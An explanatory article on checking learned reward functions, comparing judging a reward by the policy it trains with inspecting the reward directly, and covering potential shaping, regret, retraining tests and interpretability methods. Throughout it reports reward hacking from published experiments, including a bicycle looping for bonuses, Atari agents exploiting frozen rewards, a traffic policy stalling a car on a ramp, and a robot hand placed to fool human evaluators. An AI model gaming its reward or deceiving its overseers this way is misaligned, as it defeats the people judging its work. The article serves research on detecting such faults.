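# Checking a learned reward function: watching the policy it trains versus inspecting the reward itself

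## Learned rewards, the policies trained on them, and two ways to check

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a *reward function* assigns a number to each step or outcome, and training adjusts the agent to maximize the total. For an Atari game, a programmer can write the reward function by hand because the game already has a score. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or considerate driving, so for such tasks researchers fit the reward function to human data, usually with a neural network. They call the result a *learned reward* or, in work on language models, a *reward model*.

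A learned reward function can be wrong, and an agent trained on it may become very good at the wrong thing. Developers can check the reward function for faults in two ways. In the *rollout method*, they train an agent on the reward and examine what the agent does. In *direct inspection*, they examine the reward function's internals or its outputs on chosen inputs, without training anything on it. The two methods can give different results for the same reward.

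### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$ (a board position, a screen of pixels), takes an *action* $a$, arrives in a next state $s'$ and collects a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, usually a probability for each action in each state. One recorded run of a policy is a *rollout*. The *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

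$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. An *optimal* policy has the highest average return.

Language models roughly fit this scheme. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the reward model gives one score at the end, so an episode lasts a single step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also describes a version in which every token is an action. The one-step version is usually enough for judging a reward model.

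### Fitting a reward to human data

The simplest method is regression, in which a network learns to predict a number that someone has attached to each step or response. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made their test rewards this way, using the true rewards of small gridworlds and Atari games as labels.

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. To turn such choices into rewards they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If $R(A)$ is the total predicted reward of clip $A$, then the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

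$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

If two options have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap between two players' ratings. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the gap in reward.

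The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' rewards. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. For language models, *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the added amount can be any function of the prompt, and the resulting Bradley–Terry reward is still equivalent. Scores of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore give no basis for ranking the two responses.

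In practice, a language-model reward is a modified chat model. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), researchers added a layer to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that converts the model's internal representation at the end of a response into a single number. They also trained the newer *generative* kind of reward model, which writes a critique of the response and then derives a score from it. Whether ratings or comparisons make the better reward model is unsettled. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the best version of each scored about the same on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models (92.7 for regression, which uses ratings, and 93.0 for Bradley–Terry, which uses comparisons). *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two on the same underlying samples across a pool of base models, and regression did much better.

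The third source is demonstrations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring a reward function that explains what an expert did. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Each method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards.

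### Training a policy on the result

Standard reinforcement learning can train a policy on a learned reward on one of two schedules. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward and the policy together. The policy produced clips, people compared them, the comparisons updated the reward, and the policy kept training against the updated version. This gives a *co-trained* policy. The alternative is to finish the reward, freeze it, and train a new policy on it from scratch, which gives a *retrained* policy. Good behaviour from a co-trained policy is weaker evidence about the finished reward than it looks, because the policy also learned from earlier versions of the reward, and the final version was trained on comparisons of clips that the same policy produced.

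Language-model developers can also use *best-of-N* sampling, which takes less compute than training a policy. They draw N responses from an unchanged model and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

### Two faults, four outcomes

Suppose the trained policy behaves badly. Perhaps the reward was wrong. Or perhaps the reward was fine and the training algorithm failed to find a policy that scores well on it. Michaud and colleagues note that rollouts alone often leave this unclear. Crossing the state of the reward with the state of the policy gives four cases:

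| | Policy behaves well | Policy behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward right** | Both stages worked. | Policy training failed. Condemning the reward is a *false alarm*. |
| **Reward wrong** | The fault does not show. Approving the reward is a *false pass*. | The reward is at fault, possibly along with the training. |

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example of a wrong reward that passes a check of the policy's behavior. An agent can go to one of three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward correctly ranks A first but ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, so its rollouts look perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent optimizing the same reward will go to C, the user's least preferred state.

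Direct inspection can also produce both errors, but for different reasons. It gives a false pass when nobody tests the inputs where the reward is wrong, and a false alarm when the reward's values look odd but a policy trained on them would have behaved well.

### Different numbers, same best action

That last possibility is not exotic. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a whole family of changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies alone. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state. Then add to every reward the term

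$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential shaping*. For example, suppose an agent at a start state S can move to A or B, each of which leads to the end. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, with potentials $\Phi(S) = 4$, $\Phi(A) = 12$, $\Phi(B) = 2$ and $\Phi(\text{end}) = 0$.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 1 | 0.5 × 12 − 4 = 2 | 3 |
| A to end | 10 | 0 − 12 = −12 | −2 |
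| S to B | 4 | 0.5 × 2 − 4 = −3 | 1 |
| B to end | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |

Before shaping, the route through A returns 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and the route through B returns 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. After shaping they return 2 and 1, so A still beats B by the same margin of 1. But all four rewards have changed, and the largest has become the only negative one. Someone reading down the last column might well be misled into thinking that the reward penalizes the most valuable move.

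The reason is that the shaping terms cancel along the way. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. For an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_N$, what remains is

$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Both routes lost the same 4 because that is $\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's choices cannot affect. Its choices can affect where the episode ends, so the final potential has to be zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where it isn't. One final state pays 0 and has a potential of 1000, while another pays 100 and has a potential of 10. For any $\gamma$ above 10/99, shaping makes the state that pays 0 look better.

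Given that condition, even a nonsensical potential cannot change which policies are optimal, though it can slow learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) makes use of this by taking its potential from a fallible model.

Most other additions to a reward lack this protection. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 result, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining points by going round in a loop forever. If a potential replaces the bonus, each step back loses an extra 3 points and the loop has a net loss. Looping to collect the bonus is an example of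 *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The slides quote a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle did this, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The freedom to add any function of the prompt to a Bradley–Terry reward is an example of potential-based shaping. In a one-step episode whose final potential is zero, shaping adds only $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, which can be any function of the prompt.

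Gleave and colleagues accordingly treat two rewards as *equivalent* if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, regardless of where the agent starts or what its actions lead to. A *misspecification* is then a difference between the learned reward and what people want that can lead to worse behaviour in some setting. Swapping B and C is a misspecification by this definition, but potential shaping is not. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, and real training stops short of those, so two equivalent rewards can still produce different agents.

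### Regret

How much harm does a wrong reward do? The usual measure is *regret*, the true reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = G_{\text{true}}(\pi^*) - G_{\text{true}}(\pi),$$

where $\pi^*$ is optimal for the true reward and both returns are averages. In the shaping example, an agent that went to B would have a regret of 1.

Regret depends on both the policy and the environment. The agent with B and C swapped has zero regret as long as it can reach A. Gleave and colleagues observe that every policy has zero regret in a world where actions don't affect what happens next, so even an absurd reward does no damage there. Computing regret also requires the true reward, which people lack when they resort to learning one. Experimenters get round this by choosing a known reward, generating labels from it and hiding it from the learner.

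### The two checks, step by step

The rollout method runs as follows.

1. Freeze the learned reward.
2. Train a policy on it, in a simulator or on a set of prompts.
3. Record rollouts of that policy.
4. Judge the rollouts, by their return if the true reward is known and by human opinion if it isn't.

The checker needs an environment, a training algorithm with all its settings, computing power and a judge, but doesn't have to inspect the reward function itself. They look at the policy's behaviour on the inputs that the policy itself brings about (the *policy-induced distribution*). The check can start only when there is a finished reward to train on, and the result comes after the training run. It also requires somewhere safe to let the policy act, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that there may be no such place in medicine or autonomous driving. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations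 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this indirect method as typical when nobody knows the true reward.

Direct inspection trains no policy.

1. Choose inputs: ordinary cases, hand-made ones, or pairs of responses that people have already labelled.
2. Run the reward function on them and record its outputs, or measure which parts of each input the outputs depend on.
3. Compare the results with a standard, such as human labels, a known true reward, or the checker's own expectation of what ought to matter.

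The checker needs the reward function, a set of inputs (the *audit distribution*) and that standard. Techniques range from heat maps over game screens to plots of a simplified reward. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) converts a reward into a simpler equivalent one before plotting it. The checker can inspect the reward as soon as a network exists, even halfway through fitting it, and again at any later point.

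Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), carried out both checks on language-model rewards. For the rollout method, they trained a separate language model on each of several reward models, then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For direct inspection, they assembled 16,038 pairs of responses with human votes, plus 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, whose correctness a program could verify. The second set also let them simulate best-of-N, an intermediate check in which the reward model chooses among real samples from a model but no policy is trained on the reward. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is correct, but also the chance that one exploits the reward model.

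A team can combine the checks, for instance by training a policy and then inspecting the reward on that policy's own rollouts. How much weight each check deserves turns on four questions:

1. How much of a reward can anyone read off a policy, given that many rewards lead to the same behaviour?
2. When inspection finds a fault in a reward, does the fault show up in what a trained policy does?
3. Which faults can lie behind good behaviour, waiting for a change of environment or for harder optimisation?
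4. Which check finds faults sooner, and at what cost in computing and human time?

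## The case for judging a reward by the policy it trains

Developers learn a reward function to get an agent to behave in a certain way. If two rewards produce the same behaviour wherever the agent will work, the choice between them makes no practical difference, even if their values look very different. Potential shaping, for example, changes a reward's values but leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Someone inspecting the reward could mistake that change for a fault unless they knew about shaping, which they wouldn't need to know if they watched the policy instead.

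Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this thought into a guarantee. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In their driving simulator, the features recorded which lane the car was in and how far away the nearest car was. Any policy has an average discounted total for each feature:

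$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s_0) + \gamma\phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2) + \dots\right]$$

The policy's return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Suppose its totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, and the weight vector has length at most 1. Then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon.$$

This holds for every such $w$, including the true one, which can remain unknown. The policy therefore does nearly as well as the expert even if the reward used to train it is wrong.

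Their driving experiment includes a reward that an inspector might well have rejected. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in the middle lane, ignoring all other cars. The reward behind the resulting policy had a small positive weight on collisions (0.0094), so it rewarded the car for crashing. But the trained car collided slightly less than the demonstrator had, 0.054 against 0.060 on the paper's measure. Presumably the weight on the middle lane, 0.81, determined nearly all of the car's behavior.

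Judging behaviour is also easier for people than judging a reward. Christiano and colleagues wanted to handle tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes a backflip reward that the researchers wrote by hand in two hours. It produced a backflip, but a less elegant one. Anyone can compare videos of the two flips, but few people could predict which would be better by looking at either reward.

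### From inverse reinforcement learning to Atari

The practice of judging a reward by the policy it trains is older than learned rewards. Abbeel and Ng describe engineers adjusting hand-written rewards until the robot did what they wanted. Gleave and colleagues trace the rollout method for learned rewards back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). That paper also characterized the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Because so many rewards could explain the same behaviour, it was natural to ask whether the policy performed well and leave the reward's exact form open. Abbeel and Ng did this with their cars. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked a policy by looking at the results. They could not report a score because no true reward existed.

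Christiano and colleagues brought the method to deep reinforcement learning, training each policy alongside its learned reward. Where a task had a known reward, they hid it from the agent and used it to score that policy. Where it didn't, they judged the policy by watching videos. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed.

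In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, followed this up with a proper retraining test. They trained agents on nine games, using expert demonstrations and comparisons between clips. In most experiments, a program replaced the human annotator and chose the clip with the higher game score, so the score was the true reward. The largest runs used 6,800 labels and 50 million agent steps. The researchers then froze the reward from each game's best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

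Although the new agents had a finished reward from the first step, they did not do significantly better in any of the nine games. In three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) they did much worse, and their predicted reward kept climbing while their game score collapsed.

The co-trained agents had shown little sign of this. With full feedback, they averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. The Private Eye score is higher than the 42,500 of a comparable agent trained on the real game score.

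Direct checks of these rewards had also been fairly reassuring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward network's training error was close to the lowest possible given how many pairs the annotator had called equal. Ibarz and colleagues also plotted learned reward against true reward and found that the two generally agreed well over stretches of 1,000 steps. Agreement was rougher over 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and the researchers concluded that agents could exploit this in games where the learned reward came at slightly the wrong moment. The plots did contain a sign of the problem, but the researchers had to retrain an agent to see that a small timing error could ruin the score in some games and not in others.

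Ibarz and colleagues concluded that people should keep giving feedback throughout training, because they can rate an exploit poorly as soon as the agent starts using it. They saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward was frozen. The three games also show that a good score from a policy trained alongside the reward can be very weak evidence about the finished reward.

### Optimization as a search for errors

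Training the new agents revealed what the plots had not made obvious because training a policy is a search for behaviour that the reward scores highly. A behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the reward overrates it, and the second possibility matters more as the search becomes more thorough.

As a toy example, suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the learned reward's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy that maximizes the learned reward picks the most overrated behaviour, whose error will be about 3.2 on average. An inspector who examines 20 behaviours at random has less than a 3% chance of finding an error above 3. With a million behaviours to choose from, the average error of the policy's choice rises to about 4.9. Errors in real networks aren't independent, so these numbers don't carry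 over, but maximizing the reward still finds larger errors than random inspection does, and the errors grow with the number of behaviours available.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately built a reward with such an error. In their maze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Their reward, called Mirage, matched the true one everywhere except near a single spot far from the goal, where it gave more reward than the goal did. They measured its distance from the true reward with their own metric, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores shaping and scale. On data from an agent moving at random, the distance was 0.017, which made Mirage look better than a reward learned by regression, at 0.036. On data from an expert agent, which had no reason to go near the spot, the distance was practically zero.

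Training policies on the two rewards exposed the difference immediately. Returns in this maze are negative, and closer to zero is better. Policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19 and those trained on the regression reward −5.47, but those trained on Mirage averaged −30.4. Inspection did catch Mirage when the researchers mixed the random and expert data (the distance jumped to 0.397), but they had to find the right inputs first. The policy went to the spot where the reward was wrong without any such guidance.

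Training a policy on the reward exposes behaviour that the reward overrates, but it can miss good behaviour that the reward underrates. The policy learns to avoid that behaviour, so its rollouts may look merely unremarkable.

### How hard to push

"Train a policy and look" covers tests of very different strength.

| Test | What it can expose that the test above it can't |
|---|---|
| Watch the co-trained policy | Faults bad enough to show even while feedback continues |
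| Retrain from scratch on the frozen reward | Faults in situations that the co-trained policy had stopped visiting or never reached |
| Retrain with a stronger optimizer | Errors that pay off only for a more capable agent or after longer training |
| Retrain in a changed environment | Rewards for the old route to the goal instead of the goal itself |

A policy trained alongside a learned reward can perform much better than a new policy trained on the finished reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which trains a policy to imitate an expert alongside a classifier that distinguishes the two, and derives the reward from the classifier. Gleave and colleagues ran two versions of AIRL in the same maze. The co-trained policies averaged −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as training on the true reward, while policies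 retrained on the finished rewards averaged −27.3 and −30.7. They suggest that the rewards were reasonable along the paths the co-trained policy took but poor along the different paths an untrained policy takes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) measured such retraining failures in more detail.

Experimenters can check whether the algorithm caused a poor result by running the same algorithm on the true reward as a control. Here the control scored −5.19, so the poor result evidently came from the AIRL rewards rather than the algorithm.

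The best evidence about stronger optimizers comes from hand-written rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine flawed rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policy networks of different sizes on these rewards, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest. For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the networks reached a certain size and the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

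In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto the highway with little disruption. Larger ones kept the merging car stopped on the ramp so that traffic on the main road, where most of the cars were, never had to slow down. A developer who tested only the small network would have approved the reward. A simple inspection of the reward might not have revealed the flaw either, since Pan and colleagues found that most of their flawed rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

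Longer training can have a similar effect on rewards that people have already corrected. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies retrained with different random seeds were near-optimal in traffic, pandemic and glucose environments. In the glucose task, though, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward. They advise using the same number of steps for repair and retraining. That is sensible if the developers control all future training. If they don't, someone may later optimize the reward beyond the point where it is known to work.

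A changed environment also tests whether the reward describes the goal or only the actions that used to reach it. Fu and colleagues show that shaping, which was harmless in section 1, can cause problems in this test if the reward network's only inputs are the state and the action. In the earlier shaping example, turning left at S leads to A and has a shaped reward of 3, while turning right leads to B and has a shaped reward of 1. Leaving A then gives a reward of −2, and leaving B gives 0. The agent correctly turns left.

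Now swap the two roads, so that left leads to B and right leads to A, and let the network keep its old numbers:

| Turn at S | Return on the learned reward | Return on the original reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, now to B | 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Right, now to A | 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0 | 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 |

The agent still turns left and loses 7. The learned reward for "left" includes the potential of A, even though left no longer goes there. Retraining with the roads in their old positions would never have revealed this. A network that also took the next state as input could have applied the right potential, and the shaping would have stayed harmless.

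Fu and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, they moved the wall of a maze so that it blocked the old path. In the other, they shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. Their remedy was to make the reward depend only on the state. With a new policy trained on such a reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8 and did not move forward.

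The maze result is harder to rely on. Fu and colleagues found that their state-only reward was the only one that consistently got the agent to the goal after the wall moved. But when Gleave and colleagues trained policies on a state-only AIRL reward in the altered maze, the average return was −22.7, compared with −6.59 for the true reward. Two groups can apparently get opposite results from this test, so a single pass is weak evidence about the method that produced the reward.

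### When the judge can be fooled

In all these retraining experiments, the researchers could score the policy on a true reward hidden from the learner. In practice, there is often only a person watching, who can misjudge what they see. In an example from OpenAI's post, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines that helped the evaluators judge depth.

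With a true reward, the fault would have been easy to find, because the simulator tracks exactly where the hand and the object are. Without one, the test can miss the fault entirely. The evaluators approve of clips in which the hand seems to hold the object, the learned reward correctly predicts their approval, and the policy does what earns it. If the same people then judge the rollouts from the same camera angle, they will approve again, and the faulty reward will pass the check.

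The tests further down the table don't solve this. A stronger optimizer is better at finding errors in the reward, but the evaluators share some of those errors, and a policy that exploits the shared ones looks better to them. Comparing the reward with human labels has the same weakness if the labellers saw the same video. The evaluators need information that the original labellers lacked, such as a second camera angle or readings from a sensor in the robot's fingers.

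## The case for inspecting the reward itself

When a trained policy behaves badly, its developers need to know whether to refit the reward or change the training algorithm. They could find out by running the same algorithm on the true reward, but they are learning a reward because they don't have the true one. Jenner and Gleave call the rollout method brittle for this reason. Inspecting the reward avoids the problem because it involves no policy. If inspection shows that a reward function gives a high score to a car crash, the training algorithm didn't cause that error.

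Developers can also inspect a reward before they train a policy on it. Michaud and colleagues want them to find faults at that stage, and certainly before deployment. Their example is a car that learns a reward from watching a human driver. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the car may learn to reward braking when the light is on, whatever is happening on the road. A policy trained on this reward would probably be unsafe, and someone would have to let it drive to find out. An inspector could instead show the reward function the same road with the light on and then off, and compare the two scores.

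Inspecting the reward can also help with environments that nobody has tried yet. People often learn a reward, rather than just copy an expert's behaviour, so that they can reuse it under different conditions. Jenner and Gleave note that developers can rarely list all those conditions, let alone train a policy in each. But a reward function can be evaluated on any transition, even one that cannot happen in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues use this property in EPIC, the distance metric they tried on the Mirage reward.

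Relying on rollouts can even make a reward worse. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) warn of *reward overfitting*. A developer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm behaves well in one simulator may end up with a reward that works only for that algorithm and simulator.

### Are goals simpler than the means of reaching them?

Michaud and colleagues also argue that a reward may be easier to understand than a policy. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who tells it at more length in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. With three choices at each of 20 intersections, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive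 at the airport.

Michaud and colleagues expect this gap between goals and means to widen. They argue that what people want will stay about as complicated as it is now, while agents will pursue it by increasingly complicated methods as they become more capable. Even so, they expect human goals to be too complicated to write down by hand.

The passenger, though, already knows the destination. *Belief in Intelligence* states that the prediction depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight and can plan well enough to get him there. Someone inspecting a learned reward has to work out the goal from a neural network.

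The reward network may be no smaller than the policy. The HelpSteer3-Preference reward model, for example, has about 70 billion parameters, practically the same number as a policy trained from the same chat model. The size gap may not return as agents improve. A reward model has to distinguish a good answer from a persuasive bad one, and developers will probably need stronger reward models to do that as policies get better at persuasion.

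Even small learned rewards can be hard to read. Jenner and Gleave plotted rewards learned for a 10-by-10 gridworld, where a single picture can show every possible transition. They removed as much of the shaping as they could, but the plots were still very noisy.

One argument for inspecting the reward itself is that even a large reward model is easier to test than a policy. A conventional reward model returns one number for each input, and anyone can choose the input. Nadaf (2026) makes a similar point in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of language-model rewards. It notes that an ordinary language model produces a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens, so a researcher has to choose which of them to explain, whereas a reward model produces only a score. An inspector can also find a fault without understanding the whole network, since it only takes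 one pair of responses in which the clearly worse one scores higher.

This reply is convincing, but it defends a weaker claim than the original. An inspector who completely understood a goal could confirm that it was the right one, but an inspector who can only test a reward will find only the faults they think to test for. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give a false sense of security.

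### Ranking all the trajectories

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill give a different reason for not judging a reward by its policy, which is that a trained policy shows only what the reward ranks highest. They argue for testing how the reward ranks all *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions that could follow from a starting point, including mediocre and terrible ones. They also had a practical motive, because training any policy in their environments took a lot of computation and finding an optimal one was intractable.

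Their measure is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues had introduced in 2025. To calculate it, a checker takes pairs of trajectories that a person has already compared, works out each trajectory's return under the learned reward, and counts how often the reward and the person agree:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement.

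In the earlier example, the user prefers A to B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on B against C, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, even though a policy trained on this reward goes to A and looks perfect. Potential shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if the trajectories share a starting state and the final potential is zero, because it then changes all their returns by the same amount.

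As soon as the agent can no longer reach A, the lower part of the ranking matters. Muslimani and colleagues add that some agents keep learning while they are in use, so people have to deal with the agents' mediocre behaviour as well as their best.

A small experiment suggests that the coefficient also helps people write rewards that train good policies. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. A domain expert had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants studied 15 of those pairs. All 11 could see the return their current weights gave each clip, but only six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs with rewards from those six, and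 in 20% with rewards from the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

A serious weakness of the coefficient is that it gives every pair the same weight. Suppose a reward ranks 500 trajectories perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Of the 124,750 pairs, only the 499 that include the misplaced trajectory are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is 1 − 2 × 499/124,750, or 0.992. That is close to a perfect score of 1, but a policy that maximized the reward would choose the worst trajectory.

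Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the coefficient is a strong measure if the set of trajectories is large and diverse enough. They used 500 trajectories, recorded at various stages of training a policy on the *true* reward, so the behaviour ranged from clumsy to skilled. But training on the true reward does not steer the policy toward situations that the learned reward overrates. The coefficient can therefore detect widespread disagreement between the two rewards without training a policy on the learned one, but it can easily miss a rare, large error that such a policy would exploit.

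### What each technique needs and returns

Counting agreements can reveal that a reward is wrong but not what it responds to. Other techniques reveal more, and they differ in how much access they require.

| Technique | What the checker needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | The network's weights and an input | How strongly the reward responds to a tiny change in each part of the input |
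| Occlusion map | A reward function to run and an image | How much the reward changes when each region is blurred |
| Hand-made counterfactual | A reward function to run and a hypothesis | The reward for a situation invented to test the hypothesis |
| Simplification by shaping | A reward function to run and a set of transitions | An equivalent reward that is easier to plot |
| Generated counterfactual trajectory | A trained policy and an environment that can return to earlier states | Two short trajectories from the same state, with their average rewards |
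| Paired probe | Pairs of responses that differ in one feature | The feature's average effect on the score |
| Component attribution | The network's weights and a response | The amount that each internal component adds to the score |
| Activation patching | The network's weights and two responses | The change in score when one component's output is swapped |

### Gradients, blurring and invented inputs

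An *input gradient* measures how much the reward $R$ would change if each input value changed slightly. Training a network involves the same calculation for its weights. For every pixel $x_i$ of a game screen, software computes $\partial R/\partial x_i$ and colours the pixel by the size of the result. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.5, raising its brightness by 0.1 raises the reward by about 0.05.

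Gradients show only how the reward responds to small changes in its input. A reward might depend heavily on whether a car is present and still have a gradient close to zero at every pixel of the car, because slightly brightening one pixel doesn't remove the car. Michaud and colleagues found gradients most useful when each pixel means something on its own, as in a gridworld where a single pixel can mark the goal.

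For Atari, Michaud and colleagues used an *occlusion map*. They blurred one patch of the screen at a time, recorded how much the reward function's output changed, and plotted the changes as a heat map. The input was a stack of four consecutive frames, so blurring a patch hid both where an object was and how it was moving. The right amount of blur depends on the size of the objects that matter. They also tried several more elaborate methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but found they performed poorly.

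A heat map shows which parts of an input affect the learned reward, but not how they affect it. In the game Seaquest, the brightest region was the score display, which suggested that the network was detecting changes in the score. An inspector can test such a hypothesis by inventing an input, deciding in advance what the right reward would be, and checking whether the function returns it. The input doesn't have to be possible in the real environment. In one gridworld, Michaud and colleagues erased the goal from the picture, and the learned reward was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. They recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses and invented inputs to test them. The tests take longer because someone has to build each input.

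Heat maps are prone to false alarms because they treat all changes in reward as equally important. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the optimal policy, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states might change each of those rewards by only a hundredth and still send the agent to the wrong place.

### Removing the shaping before looking

Jenner and Gleave address part of this problem by simplifying the reward before inspection. They add a potential-shaping term, which cannot change the optimal policy, and adjust the potential until the reward is as simple as possible. One of their definitions of "simple" is that the rewards have a small average absolute value, which tends to push most of them to zero. Another is that the reward changes little from one step to the next. They represent the potential with a small neural network in larger environments.

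The shaped reward from the first section, with its misleading −2 for the most valuable move, shows how well this can work. Add shaping with potentials of 1 for S, −2 for A and 0 for B, again with $\gamma = 0.5$:

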